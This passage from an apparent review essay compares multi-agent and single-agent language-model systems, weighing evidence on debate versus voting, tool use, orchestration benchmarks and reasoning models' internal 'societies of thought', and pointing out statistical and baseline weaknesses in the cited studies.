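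*Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that splitting reasoning and tool use between models also improves reasoning. In a pilot test, three small models solved MATH-500 problems with and without Python, and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether their approach was sound. The share of sound approaches was generally lower with Python, by 2 to 18 percentage points depending on difficulty, though the reasoning model Qwen3-4B was an exception. The judge ignored minor arithmetic slips, which are the mistakes Python is best at preventing. The test also compares one model with and without a tool, so it can't show that two models would do better.

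Their system pairs a 1.5B mathematics model (the reasoner) with a 1.5B general model (the helper). The reasoner still writes the code. The helper reads the code and its output, then explains each in one sentence. During training, the helper writes several explanations of the same result, and the reasoner finishes the solution from each one. The helper learns to favour explanations that lead to correct answers.

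The reasoner's training signal has a problem, at least as published. Each explanation gets a score relative to the average of its group, and the reasoner then receives the mean of those scores:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma+\eta} = 0,$$

where $R_j$ is the reward for explanation $j$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\eta$ is a small constant. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the reasoner would learn nothing from this formula.

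Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 55.9% on five mathematics benchmarks for their pair of models, compared with 50.0% for the best single model. But the five scores in their table average 43.5% for the pair and 46.0% for the single model. The pair scored higher on two benchmarks, by 2.0 and 0.5 points, and lower on three. This is poor evidence for splitting the work between two models, especially as the pair has about twice as many parameters.

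Other experiments suggest that roles can share parameters with little loss in performance. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) trained a team of search agents whose roles included planning, searching, summarising and answering. With four separate 3B models, the team scored 0.529 on HotpotQA, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. With one shared 3B model, it learned slightly more slowly and scored 0.522.

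Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, likewise trained one model as both a planner and a worker that searches the web, giving each role its own instructions and context. On three research benchmarks, this beat a single agent by an average of 18.38% in relative terms. Both roles used the same parameters, so separate parameters can't explain the gain. Separate contexts may provide some of the benefit that Li and colleagues get from separate adapters, although neither experiment compares the two.

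### Does tool training carry over to other subjects?

Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model to use Python on mathematics problems, and it also improved on three benchmarks that cover science and other subjects. It averaged 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for the untrained model without tools and 38.7% for the untrained model with Python. For a 32B model, the corresponding scores were 62.0%, 51.8% and 46.6%. If reasoning and tool use mainly competed, this training might be expected to damage the models' reasoning outside mathematics.

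Some of what the agent learned clearly carried over, but the gain may come from better reasoning rather than skill with the tool, as with the model's mathematics scores. The agent used the same Python tool throughout, so the experiment can't show whether practice with Python would help it use a search engine.

Formatting probably matters as well. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for a properly formatted tool call. When Chen and colleagues removed this two-part reward, the 7B model's score on WebInstruct, the broadest of the three benchmarks, fell from 73.6% to 60.2%, about the same as the untrained model's 60.4% without any tools.

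How well training carries over also depends on the training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unfamiliar environments after training in ones with richer observations and harder planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant information to the observations during training also helped.

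## Does discussion between agents add anything to one model that reasons well?

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the best-known form of debate, in which several copies of one model debate a question and then vote on the answer. Debate produced better results than a single answer on arithmetic and other reasoning tests, and many researchers concluded that discussion improves reasoning.

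Five agents that vote often beat one agent even if they never read each other's answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the effect of voting from the effect of discussion, using results from Choi and colleagues (2025). Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents scored 74.7% by voting before they debated and 71.5% afterwards. Debate therefore looked 4.5 points better than one agent, although the discussion itself had lowered accuracy by about three points.

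### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem, and here it gives

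$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

Summarising a document can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Similarly, replacing $C$ with the team's messages $M$ can't reduce the lowest achievable error rate. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate achievable when guessing the answer $Y$ from $X$. For any rule that guesses $Y$ from $M$, someone who has $C$ can run the team's procedure to produce messages with the same probabilities, apply the rule, and be wrong equally often. The best rule for $C$ does at least as well, so $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.

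The proof assumes that the messages contain no evidence from outside $C$, which is false if the agents hold different documents. It also assumes that the guesser makes full use of $C$, but real models overlook things in long contexts. For the comparison to apply to actual agents, the single model and the group must also have the same budget.

Even if all of this holds, the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to get from the context to the answer. Suppose the task is to factor 8,051. The number determines its factors, so the question already contains all the information needed to answer it. If a colleague points out that 8,051 is $90^2 - 7^2$, the hint adds no information, but it reduces a search to one line of arithmetic, $(90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97$. The ideal guesser in the proof has unlimited computing power and wouldn't need the hint, but a language model with a few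 hundred tokens might.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar bound for debaters who all see the same prompt, but notes that it doesn't rank debate against voting at equal token counts, because discussion is one way to spend computation. The bound is even less informative about Tran and Kiela's main team, in which every worker sees the original question and so starts with all the information the single agent has. Finding out whether the team or the single agent does better therefore requires an experiment.

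### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela ran that experiment without tools, on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue that require linking several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had a budget of thinking tokens, which covered reasoning text but not prompts or final answers, so reading other agents' messages did not count towards the budget.

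In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and workers carry them out in turn. The subtask team works on separate parts of the question in parallel. The role team has two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate, two agents answer the question and criticise each other's answers, and a judge chooses between them. In the ensemble, the agents never communicate, and a judge picks one of their answers. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks.

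| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
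| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average score, though at 10,000 tokens three of the teams are within a point of it. With 100 tokens, every team except the ensemble scores higher than the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning.

A second reason to discount the teams' lead at 100 tokens is that Gemini can exceed its thinking budget. At that budget, the reported usage was between 219 and 406 tokens for the Gemini 2.5 Pro teams and 84 for the single agent. The two open models stopped at 100. Averaged over those two models, the sequential team and the debate each score about 0.28 and the single agent scores 0.26, which reduces the teams' lead from seven or eight points to two. At 1,000 tokens, excluding Gemini widens the single agent's lead over both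 teams to five points.

Agents also don't necessarily use their whole token budget. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, Qwen3 working alone used 1,462 on average and scored 0.271, while the debaters used 4,465 and scored 0.244.

The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget, such as 0.444 to 0.413 at 1,000 tokens. The debate used fewer thinking tokens than the single agent according to Gemini's reported counts (661 against 816), but about twice as many judging by the length of the visible reasoning. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question first, most of the gap closed at three of the five larger budgets, so the single agent may simply have been ending its reasoning too early.

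Sajjadi Mohammadabadi left the sequential team out of a re-analysis, arguing that it is closer to one agent refining its work than to a discussion, and found that teams led by 0.2 points on average. That figure matches the average of the debate column over all six budgets. Without the doubtful first row, debate trails by an average of 1.4 points.

The reasoning texts give some idea of how the sequential team and the single agent differ. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent missed, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team missed. The team mentioned about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered. But in 23 of the 124 questions it missed, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The choice between them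 may matter less with newer models. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.491 as a single agent and 0.489 as a sequential team.

### When the reasoning text is damaged

The inequality no longer favours a single agent that makes poor use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue by corrupting the model's own reasoning just before it wrote its answer. The single agent still led the sequential team by 0.243 to 0.217 when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the team led by 0.225 to 0.200 when 70% were replaced. Masking 70% of the words also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting words or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not.

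Nearly all of the change came from the single agent. The team had scored 0.229 with its reasoning intact, so its score hardly fell. That isn't very surprising, because the corruption applied only to private reasoning. The question and the messages between workers stayed readable, and those messages in effect preserved the team's intermediate results. The test is therefore a poor stand-in for a long or confusing document, where the damage would be in the material that both systems have to read.

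### Reading other agents or taking another sample

Because voting accounts for so much of debate's success, the fairest comparison is between debate and a larger vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) makes this comparison in 23 small models. Debate between three agents over three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with a vote over nine independent answers, debate had no advantage on GSM8K or MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average lead for debate over voting, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out.

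Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain part of this by the cost of reading. If an agent has a window of $W$ tokens for everything it reads and writes, a debate among $n$ agents leaves each of them

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens to think with, where $q$ is the length of the question, $c$ a small overhead and $m$ the length of each message. With a window of 2,000 tokens, 200 for the question and overhead, and messages of 300 tokens, an agent that reads nobody has 1,800 tokens for thinking. One of five debaters has 600.

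Let $p$ be an agent's accuracy with unlimited room and $\phi(g)$ the share of it that the agent reaches with $g$ tokens. If reading the others raises $p$ by $\Delta p$, debate can beat a vote among equally many agents only if

$$\Delta p\,\phi(g_{\text{debate}}) > p\,\bigl[\phi(g_{\text{vote}}) - \phi(g_{\text{debate}})\bigr].$$

Suppose $p$ is 80% and having less room lowers $\phi$ from 0.95 to 0.80. For discussion to help, reading the other agents' messages would have to raise $p$ by more than 15 points. Nguyen and colleagues measured the change in $p$ for four pairings of model and task and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

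One study compared voting and debate across 980 combinations of model, task, context window and group size, using open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. Voting was significantly better in 57%, and debate in 0.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting led by 42 points in a window of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point in windows of 6,000 or more. Current models have far larger windows, so debate's large losses in small windows matter little in practice. But even when the window was large enough, debate only roughly matched voting.

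Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested whether the content of the messages matters. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% using 13,982 tokens, a difference in accuracy well within the margin of error. In a placebo debate, the agents received messages about other questions and still scored 55.0%, so most of their accuracy evidently didn't depend on anything useful in the messages. In the real debate, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

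*PACE* also re-analyses nine published studies. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt by one model, the team lost its advantage in 53 once the single model could take repeated samples. Six of the nine studies were designed to audit claims about teams, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often discussion helps in general.

Discussion should help more when each agent has information the others lack. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also had two of six private facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 independent answers with about the same token use. Discussion helped, but random guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%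 using 777 tokens. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. The test used a small, older model, and a stronger one might share private facts more reliably.

### Who changes their mind

A simple model of discussion suggests why it can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, and $b$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share $p$ of the agents start out right, the change in accuracy is

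$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is negative whenever $p > a/(a+b)$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold on the assumption that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. If $a$ is 30% and $b$ is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% gain six points in a round, and agents that start at 85% lose four, though in both groups a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one. Better models may also be harder to mislead, which would lower $b$ and raise the threshold.

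*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) measured how discussion changed the accuracy of groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The same three agents voted before discussion and after two rounds of it, so extra votes can't explain the difference. On CommonsenseQA, discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups. On MMLU, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while that of a group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. On GSM8K, six of the ten groups improved.

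Overall, more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, which looks like conformity. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, however, corrections outnumbered switches from right to wrong, so the balance evidently depends on the models and the set-up.

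Models that reason seem to change their answers in debate much less than models that don't. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a model debated over three rounds. Qwen3-8B with thinking changed its answer in 2.2 to 6.1% of cases, compared with 42 to 90% for non-reasoning models of similar size. On one benchmark, debate raised the reasoning model's accuracy four points above its first-round vote of 86.0%, while letting each copy correct itself in isolation raised it by one. On two benchmarks, though, the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell by two points with debate. Debate also used 22,346 tokens per question on a set of hard arithmetic problems, compared with 1,811 for one agent.

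Agents can also sound persuaded or hostile without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. The agents expressed strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground, and in 10 to 19% when told to challenge each other. In every type of group, however, agents' final choices matched their initial ones more than 92% of the time. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the agents should have changed their answers.

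### A discussion inside one model

Reasoning models may already hold a kind of discussion on their own. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models reason well because their text simulates an exchange between different perspectives. They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and instruction-tuned models not trained to reason at length.

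Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviours in each text: asking and answering a question, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives (such as "Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling them. Its counts correlated reasonably well with a human rater's (0.63 to 0.86). Adjusted for length, the share of texts containing questions with answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. The share containing shifts of perspective was 21.3 points higher.

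These differences could be a by-product of reasoning training, so Kim, Lai and colleagues also manipulated a model's internal activity directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of features that each respond to some pattern in text. They amplified a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" in conversation while an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In these puzzles the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

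This is a large effect, but two of their other results make it harder to attribute to conversation. Steering the feature in the opposite direction made all four behaviours rarer but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. Amplifying a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about four points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one, so something about the original feature in particular seems to matter. Amplifying that feature also made the model check its results almost six more times per puzzle, and checking helps in Countdown whether or not it sounds like a conversation.

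In another experiment, the researchers trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then continued with reinforcement learning on Countdown. After 40 steps, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. A Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and it developed conversational habits even though the reward covered only correct answers and formatting. The dialogues may have helped simply because they contained more false starts and corrections to learn from. Monologues with the same checks and changes of plan would be a better control.

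Kim, Lai and colleagues are fairly cautious, writing that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal". Two of them go further in Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, where they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". The interventions don't support that claim, because they used models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on number puzzles, rather than the large models whose advantage needs explaining.

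### Are there really several voices?

Gemini also divided the reasoning texts into separate speakers and gave each a personality. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested this on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names hidden. Gemini estimated the number of speakers well and assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often Gemini would find several speakers in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

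*Position* (2025) objects to this kind of interpretation altogether. A model that writes "aha" may not have had the sudden change in understanding that the word can mark in a person. The only certain change before the next token is that the model's context contains one more word. That word can still affect what the model writes next, and the steering experiment suggests that such words sometimes do, but the effect doesn't require a second speaker.

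Words like "wait" do not always help. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes models that get stuck in repeated checking after such words, and *Oops, Wait* (2026) cites work in which removing them made reasoning more efficient.

Features found by sparse autoencoders can also be misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are more active in reasoning than in other text. Adding a few words to ordinary text activated 45 to 90% of them, depending on the model and dataset. The remaining 248 features they analysed also responded to text without reasoning, or failed to respond to reworded reasoning. They didn't test the "Oh!" feature, and its discoverers had chosen it for its link to conversation. Their results are still a reason to doubt its label, but the gain in accuracy doesn't depend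 on what the feature represents.

### Does reasoning training replace discussion?

To test directly whether discussion helps a model that reasons well, researchers would have to run the same model with and without reasoning, and with and without discussion, at matched budgets. *The Cost of Consensus* comes closest, but it compares different models. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's re-analysis, teams of reasoning models trailed repeated sampling or a budget-matched single agent by 2.8 points on average, while teams of other models trailed by 5.3. This is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning makes discussion redundant, because we would then expect the gap to be larger for reasoning models.

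Even before models learned to reason at length, discussion between agents added little to a vote on their answers. Compared with a single answer, early debates mostly added computation, in the form of extra attempts and a chance to revise. A reasoning model can now do much of that in one context, without having to shorten its findings into messages. If Kim, Lai and colleagues are right, it can also argue with itself in that context.

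But one model can't easily catch the errors it is prone to, so combining different models may help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. However, when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with Qwen, their errors overlapped less but their vote improved by only 0.3 points. Agents that can search are more likely to tell each other something new, and once they bring in outside evidence, the data processing inequality is no longer a reason to prefer a single agent.

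## What changes when communicating agents can also use tools?

Once agents can search, their messages can contain evidence that no other agent has seen. In the revenue example, an agent that has read only Birch's press release will report a rise of 30%, however long it reasons. An agent that has opened the annual report can send it a correction.

Tools also make it more useful to give each agent its own context, because search results are long and mostly irrelevant. Several subagents can search at once and send back only short summaries.

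A single agent can get some of both benefits. It can open both the press release and the annual report. It can also summarise what it has found and drop the originals, as Codex does when its context fills up. A team therefore needs to beat a single agent with the same tools and budget.

### Debaters with different sources

In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two debaters different ways of finding evidence. The debaters had to decide whether a claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. One retrieved passages from a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searched the live web. Each received the three best matches for its query. From the second round on, each debater read the other's last answer and could rewrite its query before searching again.

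The debate ended early if the two agents agreed and their answers passed two automatic checks. One check measured how much of an answer the retrieved documents supported, and the other tested whether the answer addressed the claim. If the debate had not ended after three rounds, a judge decided.

Jeong and colleagues tested what the tools contributed by changing only what the debaters could search. They used GPT-4o-mini and 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with averages calculated from their figures.

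| Tools of the two debaters | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Retrieval, none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Web search, none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Retrieval, retrieval | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Web search, web search | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Retrieval, web search | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

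Two debaters with different tools scored about eight points higher than two with the same tool, under the same limit on rounds. This fits the idea that a message is more useful when it contains new information. Jeong and colleagues suggest that debaters with identical tools tend to find overlapping documents.

The interaction between one debater's retrieval and the other's web search averages +6.5 points across four datasets. It is between +9 and +11 on three of them and −4.5 on AVeriTeC. The values for individual datasets are very noisy because each combines four scores, and a single score on 200 claims has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The average is about two standard errors from zero.

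This is synergy between two sources of evidence, but it doesn't show that combining them requires debate. One agent with both tools could have read the same documents. The study's only single agent with a tool was a ReAct agent that had document retrieval but no web search. It averaged 44.0%, below the 47.0% that GPT-4o-mini scored by answering directly.

Such a weak baseline can produce a very large interaction. An earlier debate method without tools averaged 52.9%, so the formula gives an interaction between debate and tools of 71.0 − 44.0 − 52.9 + 47.0 = +21.1 points. But the full system also had web search, repeated retrieval and automatic checks on its answers, any of which might have helped a single agent too.

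Another of their ablations tests more directly whether discussion improves searching. When the debaters had to use the original claim as their search query in every round, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1.0 on AVeriTeC, and stayed the same on FAVIQ. The largest drop is five claims out of 200. In one debate, a query about a newspaper's "ownership history" returned only part of the answer, and a later query about the relationship between two named companies returned the rest. A single agent could have refined the query in the same way after reading its own results.

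Jeong and colleagues also ran a debate method that retrieves evidence once, before the discussion starts. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 68.0%, only three points below the full system, so most of that model's gain came from having evidence to discuss. With Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was 17.5 points, so repeated searching may matter more for some models than for others.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.1% on its own, without tools. A reasoning model with both search tools would have been a much harder baseline for the team to beat.

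### Calling a tool when agents disagree

A multi-agent system can use disagreements between its agents to decide which tools to call. In *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three different vision-language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer a question about an image and explain their reasoning. Another model looks for points on which they differ and picks tools that could settle them. If one agent sees a cat and another sees a dog, for example, this model calls a tool that locates named objects in the image. Other tools read text, describe objects or work out where objects are relative to one another.

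The agents then see the tool results, along with a score for how well each agent's answer agrees with them. They discuss the question for one round, and a final model chooses an answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require both looking at an image and knowing about the world, the ablations supply all four scores for an interaction:

| Score on A-OKVQA | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
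| No tool results | 59.4 | 65.7 |
| Tool results | 62.5 | 68.9 |

Discussion raised the score from 59.4 to 65.7 without tool results (6.3 points) and from 62.5 to 68.9 with them (6.4 points). The interaction is 0.1 points, which shows no synergy between discussion and tools. This is the closest these studies come to a factorial test of the two, but the four scores come from separate ablations, and the calculation assumes that the final model saw no tool results when it combined the agents' initial answers.

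On medical scans, by contrast, debate without tools scored 53.7%, below the 56.4% of the best single model. The full system, which could also consult a specialist medical model, scored 57.8%. Tools may have offset the harm done by debate, but the best single model might have gained just as much from consulting the specialist model.

Using different models helped partly because they disagreed more. The mixed team had 1.32 disagreements per question, compared with 0.49 for three copies of one model. The full system scored 68.9 with the mixed team and 65.3 with the copies. Showing that disagreement is a good trigger for tool calls would also require a comparison with calling the same number of tools at random, or calling tools on every question.

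Sivakumaran and colleagues compared their system with two single-agent tool callers, which scored 49.9 and 47.5. In both, the model that planned the tool calls could not see the image. One of the system's three vision models scored 61.3 on its own, without tools, so the tool callers were not single-agent versions of the system.

The team also generated more tokens per question, 929 compared with 74 for Ovis2, one of its members, working alone. A vote over five Ovis2 answers scored 64.6. Based on the computation for a single answer, that vote needs about two-thirds as much computation as the team, so a larger vote might close some of the team's 4.3-point lead.

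### Many searches in separate contexts

Suppose an agent has to look up the boards of 70 companies, and each look-up adds 5,000 tokens of web pages to its context. By the end, the context holds 350,000 tokens. Since the model rereads its history at every call, it reads 5,000 tokens the first time, 10,000 the second and so on. If there are $N$ look-ups of $L$ tokens each, shared equally among $n$ agents, the total number of tokens read is

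$$n \cdot L \cdot \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}\left(\frac{N}{n}+1\right) = \frac{LN}{2}\left(\frac{N}{n}+1\right).$$

A single agent covering all 70 companies reads about 12.4 million tokens, counting text it rereads. Ten subagents, each covering seven companies, read 1.4 million tokens in total, and none has more than 35,000 tokens of web pages in its context. If each subagent returns a 700-token list, the orchestrator has only 7,000 tokens to combine. Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the single agent still has to find what it needs in a much longer context.

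A single agent could get most of this benefit by writing down the names after every seventh company and deleting the pages. It would take longer because it has to search in sequence, but the answer could be just as good.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) is the best-known account of a search team. In one example, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent failed with a slow, sequential search. On an internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The account convinced Willison, who had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication.

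The 90.2% is presumably a relative gain. If the maximum score is 100, Opus 4 alone scored at most 52.6, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The team also used far more tokens. The blog post *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* cites Anthropic's estimates that an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By these estimates, a team would use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

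Anthropic also analysed performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the team's 90.2% gain came from tokens, because the gain was measured in a different evaluation and a share of variance isn't a share of a gain. The analysis also doesn't show how a single agent would have performed with more tokens.

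According to Anthropic, teams do well mainly because they can use enough tokens on a problem. On that view, a team can keep using tokens productively after a single context would have filled up, which helps someone who wants the best possible answer and can pay for it. It doesn't mean that a team gets more out of the same number of tokens. Testing that would require giving Opus 4 alone the team's token budget and a way to clear its context.

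### Splitting the question and combining the answers

An orchestrator has to reason about how to divide a task and how to interpret the results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolated these abilities by preventing the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself. It could only create subagents, choose a model for each from a fixed pool, assign the work and combine the results. Part of the task material was also hidden from the orchestrator to limit its reliance on its own knowledge.

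The benchmark has eight tasks with 50 examples each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both as an orchestrator and as a single agent, so its scores appear here beside those of GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator.

| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator | GPT-5.4 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 31.6 | 44.0 | 83.0 |
| Downloading sets of files | 40.1 | 34.3 | 87.8 |
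| Questions about many long texts | 16.1 | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| Reviewing a research paper | 65.4 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Diagnosing a software failure | 3.2 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Treasure hunt | 0.5 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Writing a long survey article | 26.2 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| Filling a table from web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 | 38.7 |
| Average | 23.8 | 33.1 | 50.5 |

Because the two orchestrators drew on the same pool of subagents, the 17-point difference between their averages comes from how well they divided the work, chose models and combined the results. On mathematics, an orchestrator may also have solved part of the problem while dividing it. The difference is good evidence that reasoning affects how much a team with tools can achieve.

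It is harder to say what Haiku gained from having a team. Stronger subagents can't explain much of the improvement, since no model in the pool averaged more than 24.4 alone. The largest gain came on the task with many long texts, totaling more than 200,000 tokens per question, where separate contexts should help most. But the team could also spend more than the single agent. Haiku did worse as an orchestrator on two tasks, including file downloads, where the agents had to pick the right version of each file from many near-duplicates.

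Gao and colleagues had a language model grade the orchestrators' work. Across models, orchestrators got lower grades for combining results than for dividing the task or assigning the parts, and the gap was largest for the survey articles and the web-search tables. This fits the earlier finding that sequential teams sometimes reached the correct answer in their reasoning but left it out of their final answer.

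Working in parallel seems to matter less for accuracy. On the web-search tables, GPT-5-mini alone scored 6.3, and a vote among the models in the pool, without communication, scored 26.7. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 when it directed subagents one after another in a different framework, and 38.7 when it directed them in parallel. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 working alone, so the 12-point gap between the vote and the teams it directed could come from the stronger model.

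Orchestrators can also improve with advice. Gao and colleagues put a summary of lessons from earlier runs, including notes on each subagent model's strengths, in GPT-5.4's context. Scores rose by about 6.5 points on failure diagnosis and survey writing, and by 0.25 on questions about long texts. The notes on the models helped most. However, the lessons came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

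In a smaller experiment, described in *Agent-as-Tool*, Yanfei Zhang (2025) trained a 7B Qwen model as a planner that sends requests to a search agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The search agent can search several times and returns a summary, so the planner never sees the raw results. Before training, the planner often passed on the whole question almost unchanged. After reinforcement learning on 180 questions, it was better at asking for one fact at a time.

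These are averages over four benchmarks of questions that take several facts to answer. The strict score requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the lenient score only requires the response to contain it.

| | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with search, no planner | 33.7 | 55.2 |
| With planner, before training | 38.4 | 55.8 |
| With planner, after training | 40.9 | 58.1 |
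| Search-R1, a single trained agent | 44.7 | 58.2 |

Adding an untrained planner to the search agent barely raised the lenient score, and training the planner added 2.3 points. The team then matched Search-R1, which reads raw search results in a single context. On the strict score, the team beat Search-R1 on one benchmark and lost on three. A single agent can therefore learn to handle raw search results about as well as a team that summarises them. The comparison doesn't show that a single context is better, because the planner had much less training.

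### Training the orchestrator

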